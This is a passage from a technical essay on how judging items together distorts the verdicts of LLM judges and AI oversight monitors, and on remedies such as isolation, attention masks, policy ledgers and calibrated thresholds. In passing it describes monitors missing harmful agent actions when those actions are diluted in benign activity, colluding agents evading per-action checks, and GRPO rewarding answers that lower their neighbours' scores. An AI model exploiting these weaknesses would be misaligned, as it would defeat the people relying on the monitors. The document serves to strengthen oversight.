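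Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested prompts that told the judge to imitate a person with a particular personality. Psychologists have linked some traits, such as openness to experience, with weaker priming in people. The researchers wrote prompts for ten personalities, each with a high or low level of one of five traits, and repeated the 2024 threshold-priming test with each prompt. For three of the ten personalities, the table shows how many of eight set-ups had a smaller gap between scores after strong and weak openings than without a personality prompt.

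| Personality | GPT-3.5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High agreeableness | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| High openness | 2 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Low neuroticism | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Low neuroticism was the only one of the ten personalities that reduced priming in more than half of the set-ups for each of the three models. With that many personalities and no significance test, this result could be luck. The counts also don't show how much priming fell or whether the scores stayed accurate, which matters because a judge that gave every passage the same score would show no priming. All three models are also now old.

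### Training a judge to ignore order

An operator that controls a model's weights can train it to depend less on order. Frohmann and colleagues do this by showing the model the same 20 documents in two random orders and penalising any difference between a document's two scores. For each document, the quantity that training minimises is

(s₁ − t)² + λ × variance of the scores across orders,

where s₁ is the score in the first order, t is a target score and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The target usually comes from the same model before training, so the method needs no human labels. Both terms are necessary, because without the target the model learns to give consistent scores that have nothing to do with relevance.

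They compared versions of Qwen3-4B on three tasks. The first column below shows how much the sets of documents selected under different orders overlapped. The second shows how often a new order changed another model's answer based on the five top-scoring documents. The third shows how often the model's choice of best and worst changed among several answers it scored for a question.

| Version of Qwen3-4B | Overlap of selections | Reader's answer changed | Best and worst changed |
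|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.44 | 22% | 88% |
| Untrained, averaged over ten orders | 0.71 | 16% | 64% |
| Trained on one order | 0.66 | 18% | 87% |
| Trained on shuffled orders, no penalty | 0.76 | 16% | 71% |
| Trained with the penalty | 0.84 | 13% | 66% |

A single run of the model trained with the penalty was more consistent than the average of ten runs of the untrained model on two of the three tasks, and ranking quality did not decline. The method requires extra computation only during training, where using two orders roughly doubles the work of each step. The main model took about 90 GPU-hours to train.

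This method reduces the dependence on order but does not guarantee its removal, and the choice still changes 66% of the time. The training shuffles documents within a prompt, so it does not directly teach the model to ignore a change of neighbours, but it seems to help with that too. When the researchers replaced one document in the pool of 100, instability in the ranking was 0.031 for the model trained with the penalty and 0.099 for the one trained on a single order (0.5 would mean that the rankings before and after were unrelated). The scoring method uses placeholder grades, so these results don't show whether such training would protect a judge from being influenced by its own earlier verdicts.

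### One item per call

If an operator gives the judge one item per call, other items can't influence the verdict because they aren't in the input. This holds for any kind of item, including agent transcripts, on which nobody appears to have tested the remedies above.

Separate calls require the model to process the instructions for every item, but prefix caching avoids most of this repeated computation. A language model processes text from left to right, so its intermediate results for the instructions are the same whatever follows them. The server can store and reuse these results for every item. All the shared text, including the request for a verdict, must come before the item. Xie and Alanwar's prompts put the request at the end, so they would need rearranging.

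Cached instructions still add work. *Read Once, Answer Many* (2026) points out that the model has to read the stored results for every token it writes, separately for each request. Several research groups have written GPU programs that handle the shared part for many requests at once.

### Hiding items from one another

An attention mask can keep items separate inside a single prompt. When a language model processes a token, a mechanism called attention decides how much to draw on each earlier token. The weight of token j is

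exp(a_j + m_j) ÷ the sum of exp(a + m) over all tokens,

where a_j measures how relevant token j seems and m_j is the mask. The mask is 0 for a visible token and minus infinity for a hidden one. Since exp(−∞) is 0, a hidden token has no weight at all.

Hiding the neighbours' texts from an item is not enough to make its verdict separable. Xie and Alanwar note that in several earlier masking methods, the text the model writes after the items can still draw on all of them. The model must therefore write each verdict using only the shared instructions and that verdict's item, without access to the other verdicts, because those carry information about their own items.

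The input must not reveal which slot an item is in. Models receive a position number for each token, and a label such as "item 14" also reveals where the item is. Each item and its verdict must therefore keep the same position numbers and the same kind of label whichever slot the item is in.

*One Pass, Any Order* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) measured how much the mask and the position numbers each contribute. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B to rank 25 films for a user and compared its rankings when the films came in different orders. On their measure of agreement, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

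| Training | Agreement between orders | Ranking quality (top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.886 | 0.768 |
| Shared position numbers only | 0.539 | 0.247 |
| Mask only | 0.919 | 0.730 |
| Mask and shared position numbers | 0.988 | 0.726 |

Without the mask, shared position numbers did harm, possibly because the model could see several films in the same place and could not tell them apart. Using the mask and shared position numbers together nearly eliminated the effect of order. The method scores each film from the probabilities of the film's own text, so no written verdicts could leak from one film to another.

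Isolation lowered ranking quality by 0.04 for films. The largest drop in the top five was 0.05, when the larger Mistral-7B ranked books. Bito and colleagues suggest that the model loses useful comparisons between candidates. That loss matters for ranking items, but much less when each item should be judged independently.

*Intra-Prompt Parallel Decoding for Common-Context Question Answering* (Glavas, Vedula and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that applies a mask to written answers and needs no training. The method puts a document and many questions about it into one prompt and writes all the answers in parallel, one token of each at a time. The mask limits each answer to the document, its own question and the tokens already written for that answer. Depending on the model and collection, 91 to 100% of answers exactly matched those from separate prompts, and the researchers attribute the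 mismatches to rounding. On short passages, the method answered four to seven times as many questions per second as ordinary separate prompts.

This arrangement closely resembles a judge that checks one item against many criteria, with the item as the document and the criteria as the questions. A mask would let the judge read a long transcript once and still prevent a halo effect between criteria. However, Glavas and colleagues found that ordinary prefix caching was faster for documents of about 12,000 tokens with one-token answers.

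*Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a classifier that uses such a mask in both training and use, so the model never learns to rely on neighbouring questions or answer options. Masks generally require control over the software that runs the model, so customers of commercial models usually have to make separate calls instead.

### What isolation costs

Xie and Alanwar give a formula for comparing separate calls with batches. Let S be the number of tokens in the shared instructions, L the number in each item, k the number of items in a batch, and c the price of a cached token as a fraction of the normal price. The input cost per item, in units of one normal token, is

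- one item per call, with cached instructions: cS + L
- a batch without caching: S/k + L
- a batch with cached instructions: cS/k + L

Suppose the instructions have 2,000 tokens, each item has 500, a batch holds 25 items and cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. Isolating each item in its own call without caching costs as much as 2,000 + 500 = 2,500 normal-price tokens per item. Caching the instructions reduces this to 0.1 × 2,000 + 500 = 700. A batch costs 2,000/25 + 500 = 580 per item without caching and 0.1 × 2,000/25 + 500 = 508 with it. Isolation with caching therefore saves 94% as much as an uncached batch does.

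The extra cost depends mainly on the length of the items.

| Item | Isolated, cached | Batch of 25, uncached | Batch of 25, cached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post of 25 tokens | 225 | 105 | 33 |
| Answer of 500 tokens | 700 | 580 | 508 |
| Transcript of 50,000 tokens | 50,200 | 50,080 | 50,008 |

For short posts, isolation costs about twice as much as an uncached batch and seven times as much as a cached one, so a platform with a billion posts has good reason to batch. But for 50,000-token transcripts, isolation costs 0.2% more than an uncached batch and 0.4% more than a cached one. A batch of 25 such transcripts would also be 1.25 million tokens long, and 800,000 tokens of harmless activity was enough to make Martin and Roger's monitors miss far more harmful actions.

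Isolation is cheaper than an uncached batch whenever c is less than 1/k. If cached tokens are billed at a tenth of the normal price, isolation is cheaper for any batch of fewer than ten items. Voting costs much more. Judging 500-token answers in five orders costs 5 × 508 = 2,540 per item even with caching, which is over three times as much as isolation, and most of the flips remain.

The formula leaves out several costs:

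- **Output.** Operators pay for the tokens that the judge writes, which often cost more than input tokens. A judge that reasons at length about each item writes about as much in either arrangement, which makes the relative difference smaller. A judge that returns one digit repeats some formatting in every separate reply.
- **Storing the cache.** The first call has to process the instructions in full, and the provider may charge extra for storing them. This matters little over thousands of items, but more for an operator who sends a few calls a day and has to rebuild the cache each time.
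- **Minimum length.** Xie and Alanwar report that Anthropic and OpenAI cache only instructions of at least 512 to 4,096 tokens, depending on the model. If the minimum is above 2,000, isolation in the example costs 2,500 instead of 700.
- **Number of calls.** A batch of 25 replaces 25 requests, which can matter if a provider limits requests per minute.

Anthropic charges at most a tenth of the normal price for cached tokens, as does OpenAI for GPT-5.6 and later models. An operator that runs its own model can cache instructions of any length at almost no cost, so judging each input in isolation costs about as much as judging a batch with cached instructions.

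### Noise between separate prompts

Separate prompts can still affect one another slightly through rounding, because servers process many requests together on one chip. This rounding noise changed 0.5 to 2.1% of decisions on harm and grading in Xie and Alanwar's main study. They measured it with prompts of 25 items, so the rate for single items could differ.

The noise arises because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result. With three digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each small addition rounds away, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A GPU splits long sums among its processors in whatever way is fastest for the amount of work, which depends on how many requests arrive together. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the numbers computed for a request do not depend on what the other requests contain. So this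 noise, unlike cross-contamination, cannot make a verdict depend on a neighbour's content.

Processing requests together may matter more for judges that reason before they answer. Gond and colleagues generated 512-token replies to 350 prompts, first one at a time and then alongside varying numbers of other requests. The two versions of a reply usually matched for hundreds of tokens, but once one token differed, the rest soon diverged.

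Engineers can remove the noise by making the GPU add numbers in the same order every time, but this slows the system down. In one test by Gond and colleagues, a server with eleven requests wrote 931 tokens per second normally and 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer, because all eleven had to use the slower method. Two systems from 2026 reduce this cost:

- **Checking afterwards.** LLM-42 writes quickly, then recomputes the recent tokens in a fixed way and goes back if any of them differ. Only requests that need repeatable answers pay for the check, and more than half of requests never have to go back.
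- **Fixing the amount of work.** Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, read each prompt by itself, then write replies in groups of constant size, filling any empty places with dummy requests. Their system was 15 to 324% faster than the slower method. On each of three large models, 32 test prompts gave identical short replies alone and in a group of 32. The dummy requests waste most of the work when few real ones are waiting, so the method suits large offline jobs better than live monitoring.

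Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. New GPU code can also reintroduce the noise. *God Does Not Play Dice* (Bao, Wang and Chen, 2026) examined 83 GPU programs written by AI agents and found 19 whose output for one input depended on what else the chip was processing. When the researchers added a check for this to the agents' work, the share of programs that passed rose from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the programs kept about 92% of their speed advantage.

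Repeatable arithmetic ensures that the same prompt always gets the same reply, but it does not reduce contamination within a batch, because changing an input's neighbours changes the prompt.

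## What follows for the design of AI oversight?

An overseer should judge an item alone when the question concerns only that item. If the question requires judging several items together, the overseer should also record a separate verdict on each and test whether irrelevant changes alter the joint verdict. The experiments behind this advice used short texts, so applying it to monitors of AI agents is an inference.

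### Separate scores before a joint reading

Some monitors score every session separately and pass a few to a second stage, which reads related sessions together. The second stage is worth having because checks on individual actions gave no measurable protection against colluding agents in tests by Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (*ORBIT*, 2026). But reading sessions together also means that each one can affect how the others are judged. This suggests that the system should save each session's separate score before the joint reading begins, and that the joint stage should add a second score instead of replacing the first.

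Suppose a monitor gives a session a suspicion score of 0.7 when judging it alone and 0.3 when judging it with four others. The other sessions may have shown that a strange request was part of an approved test, in which case 0.3 is the better score. Or they may have been so much worse that this session looked mild by comparison. A reviewer who sees only the 0.3 can't distinguish this session from any other with a low score. If the system keeps both scores, the reviewer can find the sessions whose scores dropped most and reread them alongside different ones.

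Overwriting the first stage's verdict also destroys the only verdict that no neighbouring input could have influenced. The operator can then no longer count how many alarms the joint stage cancelled, or check whether the first stage still has the expected false-alarm rate.

A stricter design would never let the joint stage cancel an alarm. That would protect against contrast, but it would lose one benefit of reading sessions together, the reduction in false alarms found in several tests of joint monitors. An untested compromise is to allow a cancellation only when the joint stage cites the passage that explains the suspicious action, and to send people a random sample of the cancelled alarms. The joint stage should also give its score before it receives the separate scores, so that they cannot influence it.

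Another option is to judge inputs together only during training. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* scores several solutions together to train a model that finds the first wrong step, but the finished model reads each solution alone. On the hardest of four collections of maths problems, it scored 39.8 out of 100, compared with 26.6 for the original model judging solutions separately. The paper credits joint scoring for the improvement, but the original model also lacked the extra training. Solutions scored together could still have distorted the training signal, but when the finished model judges a solution, the others cannot affect its verdict.

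### Comparisons and irrelevant options

Developers often create training data by asking a judge which of two answers is better. A preference for A over B should survive changes that do not matter, such as swapping their places or adding a third answer that is worse than both. It need not survive adding a strong third answer, which might reasonably change what the judge expects from the other two. Separability is the wrong standard for these comparisons because each answer is supposed to influence the verdict on the other.

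In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had two Llama-3 models compare answers A, B and C, then replaced C with D. This reversed the preference between A and B in 7% of cases for the larger model and 11% for the smaller one. The figures rose to 14% and 17% when the replaced answer came first in the prompt. Some of the reversals may have been reasonable or random, because the third answer was not always the worst and the researchers do not report how often the preference changed without a replacement.

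*Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) tested Jev, the classifier that Xie and Alanwar also studied, on sorting bank customers' questions. Adding one option changed the top choice on 5 to 6% of questions, or on 15% when the option was a clone of an existing one. Accuracy hardly changed, from 0.855 before the addition to between 0.853 and 0.861 after it.

The strictest test used images instead of text. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked five open models to choose the best of three images made for the same prompt. They then added a fourth image that the same model had rated lower than the two leading ones and had rejected in direct comparisons with them. They tried up to fifty such images for each set, and in 34 to 46% of sets the winner depended on which one they added. When the fifty were near-identical copies of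 one bad image, the winner varied in 9 to 18% of sets. However, a single bad image changed the winner only about as often as a plain grey square did, so these models seem to be sensitive to almost any addition.

Chang and colleagues' remedy never shows the judge more than two images. The judge compares each pair in both orders, and the method adds its log-odds for A from the two comparisons. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B.) If the judge's real preference for A is d and its bias towards the first image is b, the sum is

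(d + b) + (d − b) = 2d,

so a constant bias cancels. With d = 0.4 and b = 0.9, the judge picks whichever image comes first, but the sum is 0.8 and correctly favours A. A third image cannot affect this result because the judge never sees it. It could still change the overall winner if the preferences were circular, so a further rule first removes any candidate that loses to a rival which also beats everything the candidate beats.

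Choosing the best of eight images in this way takes 56 calls. This method captured 64% of the possible gain in quality, as measured by an independent scoring model, compared with 48% for one joint call and 43% for separate ratings. Judging items alone is therefore not always best, because separate ratings can be too coarse to distinguish close candidates.

Comparing answers in pairs has its own weakness, because style can sway the judge more. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the losing answer in a more assertive, wordy or flattering style without changing its content. This reversed about 35% of preferences when the judge compared the answers directly, but only 9% when it scored them separately. These results suggest that a sensible approach is to use pairs to rank close answers and separate scores to check whether the winner is really better.

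Developers should also test for order effects when a judge scores each answer separately. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a cosmetic reordering of the scoring rubric changed the top-ranked answer on 15 to 41% of prompts. They should keep a record of the order that the judge saw, as *OSCAR* (2026) does. If they relabel the preferred answer as A in every comparison, nobody can later estimate the judge's position bias.

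When two AI systems debate before a judge, each side's argument is also meant to affect how the judge assesses the other's, since a good rebuttal should weaken the argument it answers. The faults to test for are the same as with pairs, and speaking order has already been found to strongly affect human judges.

To test an AI judge, researchers could swap the order of two opening statements written in advance. Rerunning the debate with the other side first would be a poorer test, because the second speaker can reply to the first, so the arguments would change too. Researchers could also add a third side with an obviously wrong answer and check whether the judge's preference between the original two changes. Both suggestions are inferences from the work on comparisons.

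### Rewards for a group of answers

Many developers train models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, a judge scores them, and training makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The signal for answer k is its advantage,

A_k = r_k − r̄,

where r_k is the answer's reward and r̄ is the average reward in the group. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Other answers are supposed to affect r̄, but with a joint judge they can also change r_k itself.

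Subtracting the average removes any shift that is the same for every answer, so a judge that is equally stricter with all of them does no harm. Unequal shifts do matter. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that errors in a judge's scores can reverse the sign of an advantage when they are about as large as the real difference in quality. Suppose an answer deserves a score 0.05 above the group's average, but its neighbours' influence lowers its score by 0.10 relative to that average. Its advantage becomes −0.05, and training makes the answer less likely even though it is better than average.

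OpenPipe's *RULER*, a tool for training agents, already uses joint rewards. It gives a judge all the transcripts in a group and uses the judge's scores, from 0 to 1, directly as GRPO rewards. OpenPipe argues that ranking is easier than absolute scoring and that GRPO needs only relative scores. But using relative scores doesn't protect against contamination, because they are distorted when some transcripts' scores shift more than others. OpenPipe recommends four to eight transcripts per group and warns that very large groups can confuse the judge. On three of its four test tasks, models trained this way slightly outperformed models trained with hand-written rewards, so if there was contamination, it did not stop the training from working.

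*Prioritizing the Best* (2026) describes a narrower use of side-by-side judging. A program first removes the wrong answers, then a judge compares the correct ones and sorts them into tiers. A correct answer with weaker reasoning can receive a penalty if the model also wrote better ones. This dependence on the other answers is intended, but a penalty that changed with their order would be a fault.

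Chang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of the problem. When they shuffled groups of eight images, the judge's top choice changed in 62.5% of groups, and at least one advantage changed sign in 89%. They then trained an image generator with different rewards from the same judge. The version trained on pairs compared in both orders beat the original model on 11.4 percentage points more prompts than the version trained on joint scores did, and on 10.2 points more than the version trained on separate ratings. Pairs also allow finer distinctions, so removing contamination may not account for all of the improvement, and whether the improvement would carry over to text is an open question.

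Contamination could also teach a model to make its neighbours look bad. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, prove that GRPO does not just follow an answer's own reward when rewards depend on the group. In expectation, it follows

own reward + α × (total reward of the other answers), with α = −1/(K − 1),

where K is the number of answers. The negative sign means that an answer gains by lowering the others' rewards. Suppose four answers would each score 0.6, so that every advantage is zero. If one of them causes the judge to lower the other three to 0.4, the average falls to 0.45. That answer's advantage rises to +0.15 although it is no better than before, and the others get −0.05.

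Gao and colleagues studied rewards for variety. In one experiment, they rewarded a model for matching the range of human opinion, but GRPO with two samples per question made it converge on the majority answer, and its error rose from 0.20 to 0.49. They did not study contaminated judges, but we can infer that the same theory covers a joint judge that sees the answers in random order.

The correction, which credits each answer with its full effect on the group's reward, would not fix a judge that shows contrast, because it would reward a bad answer for raising its neighbours' scores. Developers would do better to find the problem before training, by scoring the same groups in several orders and counting how many advantages change sign. OpenPipe's software also keeps any separately assigned rewards alongside the joint ones, which gives developers a second check.

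### Many policies for one transcript

An organisation may have to check stored transcripts against many policies, including some that it writes only after an incident. Putting all the policies in one prompt risks a halo effect between them, while rereading a long transcript for every policy is expensive. Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026), in *Write Once, Check Many*, avoid both problems with a reusable ledger:

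1. A writer model reads the transcript once, without seeing any policy. It writes a factual account of each action with its targets, amounts and outcome, and gives no verdict.
2. A reader model receives this ledger and one policy, but not the transcript. It returns a verdict and a suspicion score from 1 to 10.
3. Each further policy gets a new call with the same ledger.

The reader's prompt includes only one policy, so other policies cannot affect the verdict, and the ledger contains no earlier judgement for the reader to copy.

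The researchers tested this on 900 transcripts and eight sets of policies, using the same 12-billion-parameter model to write and read the ledger. Reading the ledger was significantly more accurate than rereading the transcript on four sets, and the other four showed no significant difference. On a rule against emailing anyone the user had not mentioned, the AUROC was 0.84 with the ledger and 0.59 with the full transcript. Checking eight policies with the ledger took 45,000 to 50,000 tokens per transcript, including the tokens used to write it, compared with 240,000 for rereading. For a single policy, the ledger takes slightly more tokens than rereading.

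Nagarajan and colleagues also made small edits to policies to reverse the correct verdict on the same transcript, such as setting a spending limit one cent above or below the largest purchase. A reader that judged only how suspicious the transcript looked would get one version of each policy wrong. The ledger reader got both versions right in 88% of pairs, compared with 60% for the same model with the full transcript.

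Ledgers did worse than rereading the transcript when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. On transcripts of agents operating a computer, the AUROC was 0.77 with the ledger and 0.90 with the transcript. Ledgers also did worse on policies about what a message said, and some failed to record whether the user or the agent had taken an action. The method prevents policies from influencing each other, but a fact missing from the ledger affects every later check. Nagarajan and colleagues advise organisations to keep the original transcripts and to have a person read them before any serious decision.

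If an organisation knows all its policies in advance, one call may be enough to check them all. On ten policies for a calendar assistant, rereading had an AUROC of 0.58 with one policy per call, 0.80 with five and 0.76 with ten. Rereading with ten policies per call cost about the same as using ledgers.

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) also found that medium-sized groups of criteria worked best in one test in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They measured a judge's agreement with experts by kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). On 116 criteria for one research project, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.60 in a single call and 0.79 when the criteria were split across several calls. A larger token budget for the single call did not help. In a further comparison, groups of 32 criteria gave a kappa of 0.86, while judging one criterion per call gave 0.73 and used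 about 23 times as many input tokens.

Complete isolation can therefore be worse when the criteria concern the same piece of work, perhaps because related criteria help explain one another. The study varied how many criteria were in a call but not which ones, so it measured overload more than contamination. Dividing the criteria made little or no difference when each check was easy. Akinwande and colleagues also tried debate and other exchanges within the smaller groups, and found that these affected accuracy less than dividing the criteria did.

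### False alarms and shared errors

A threshold set on transcripts judged alone can give a very different false-alarm rate when the monitor judges them in batches. The figures below assume normally distributed scores, with harmful transcripts averaging two standard deviations above innocent ones, and a threshold that flags 5% of innocent transcripts judged alone.

| Effect of batching on every score | Innocent transcripts flagged | Harmful transcripts caught |
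|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 64% |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 1.6% | 44% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 12.6% | 80% |

Among 100,000 innocent transcripts, there would be 5,000, 1,600 or 12,600 false alarms. The false-alarm rate can also rise when neighbours push scores up as often as down, because this spreads the scores out. If neighbours add a quarter to the variance, a 5% rate becomes 7.1%. An operator who batches transcripts should therefore set the threshold using batches of the same size as those in use, with a realistic mixture of cases. Testing only batches of innocent transcripts would not measure how often an innocent one raises an alarm when judged alongside a harmful one.

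Verdicts from the same batch may also share errors, in which case they provide less evidence than the same number of independent verdicts. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect,

1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the batch size and ρ is the correlation between verdicts in the same batch. With batches of 25 and an assumed correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.05 = 2.2. A sample of 1,000 verdicts then carries the information of about 1,000 / 2.2 = 455 independent ones. If the operator measures a false-alarm rate of 5%, the 95% margin of error is 2.0 percentage points instead of 1.4.

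The result depends heavily on the correlation, which nobody appears to have measured for agent transcripts. At a correlation of 0.01, the 1,000 verdicts would be equivalent to 806 independent ones, and at 0.20 to only 172. Adding batches helps more than enlarging them. With a correlation of 0.05, 40 batches can never be equivalent to more than 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent verdicts, however many items each contains.

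Treating verdicts as independent can change a study's conclusion. When Akinwande and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on legal documents, dividing the criteria across several calls improved its kappa by 0.039 over a single call with the same total budget. The improvement was statistically clear when the analysis treated every verdict as independent, but not when it treated each legal task as one unit.

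Shared errors also weaken a monitor that gets several chances to catch the same attack. If the monitor catches 60% of harmful transcripts and an attack produces five, it misses all five 1.0% of the time when its errors are independent. Under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated outcomes, a correlation of 0.05 raises this to 1.9%. This suggests that a first stage that must use batches should put related transcripts in different batches and leave reading them together to the second stage. Keeping different users' items apart also improves security. *Efficient but Vulnerable* (Yue and Yao, 2025) showed that a hostile item can affect a model's answers to other items.

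### Appeals and fairness

People can reasonably object if the verdict on their work depends on whose work was judged with it. Two students who write the same answer may get different marks because they were in different batches, and the judge's stated reasons would probably not reveal the cause. Xie and Alanwar connect this problem to older research on the fairness of arbitrary decisions by machine-learning systems. They conclude that graders should judge items separately when the decisions matter to the people being judged, or at least measure how batching changes the verdicts.

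The risk of an inconsistent decision is not equal for everyone. In Xie and Alanwar's harm and grading tests, decisions changed more often when the judge was unsure about an item, although many also changed when it was sure. The changes can also follow a pattern. After a switch to batches, Gemma-4 flagged far fewer of the comments that target a race, so the targets of that abuse lost protection. Human graders are inconsistent too, but an operator can remove the inconsistency that comes from batching by judging items separately, while inconsistency in people is much harder to remove.

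An appeal needs a different procedure from the original decision. Judging the same batch again would usually repeat the verdict and seem to confirm it. Using a new random batch would give people who appeal another chance to pass, regardless of the quality of their work. If an answer passes in half of all batches, a student willing to appeal once has a 75% chance of passing, compared with 50% for an equally good student who never appeals. This suggests it would be fairer to judge the item alone with fixed instructions, or to ask a person who has not seen the first verdict. The new verdict could still be wrong, but it would not depend on anyone else's work.

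Appeals mostly correct errors that hurt the person being judged. A student who passed because of the batch they were graded in has no reason to complain, and neither does a user whose misuse the monitor missed. The operator should therefore also recheck a random sample of unchallenged decisions. For both appeals and rechecks, it has to store each verdict with the instructions, the model version, the other items and their order. It can then tell a person who appeals whether the decision changes when the judge sees their item alone, without revealing what the other items contained.

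If a monitor suspends accounts because of linked sessions, it should also tell users what the link is so that they can contest it. A user suspended over a shared payment card, for example, can show that the card was stolen or that a relative uses it. An account should never be suspended just because the monitor judged one of its sessions in the same prompt as a suspicious one, since this gives the user nothing to rebut.
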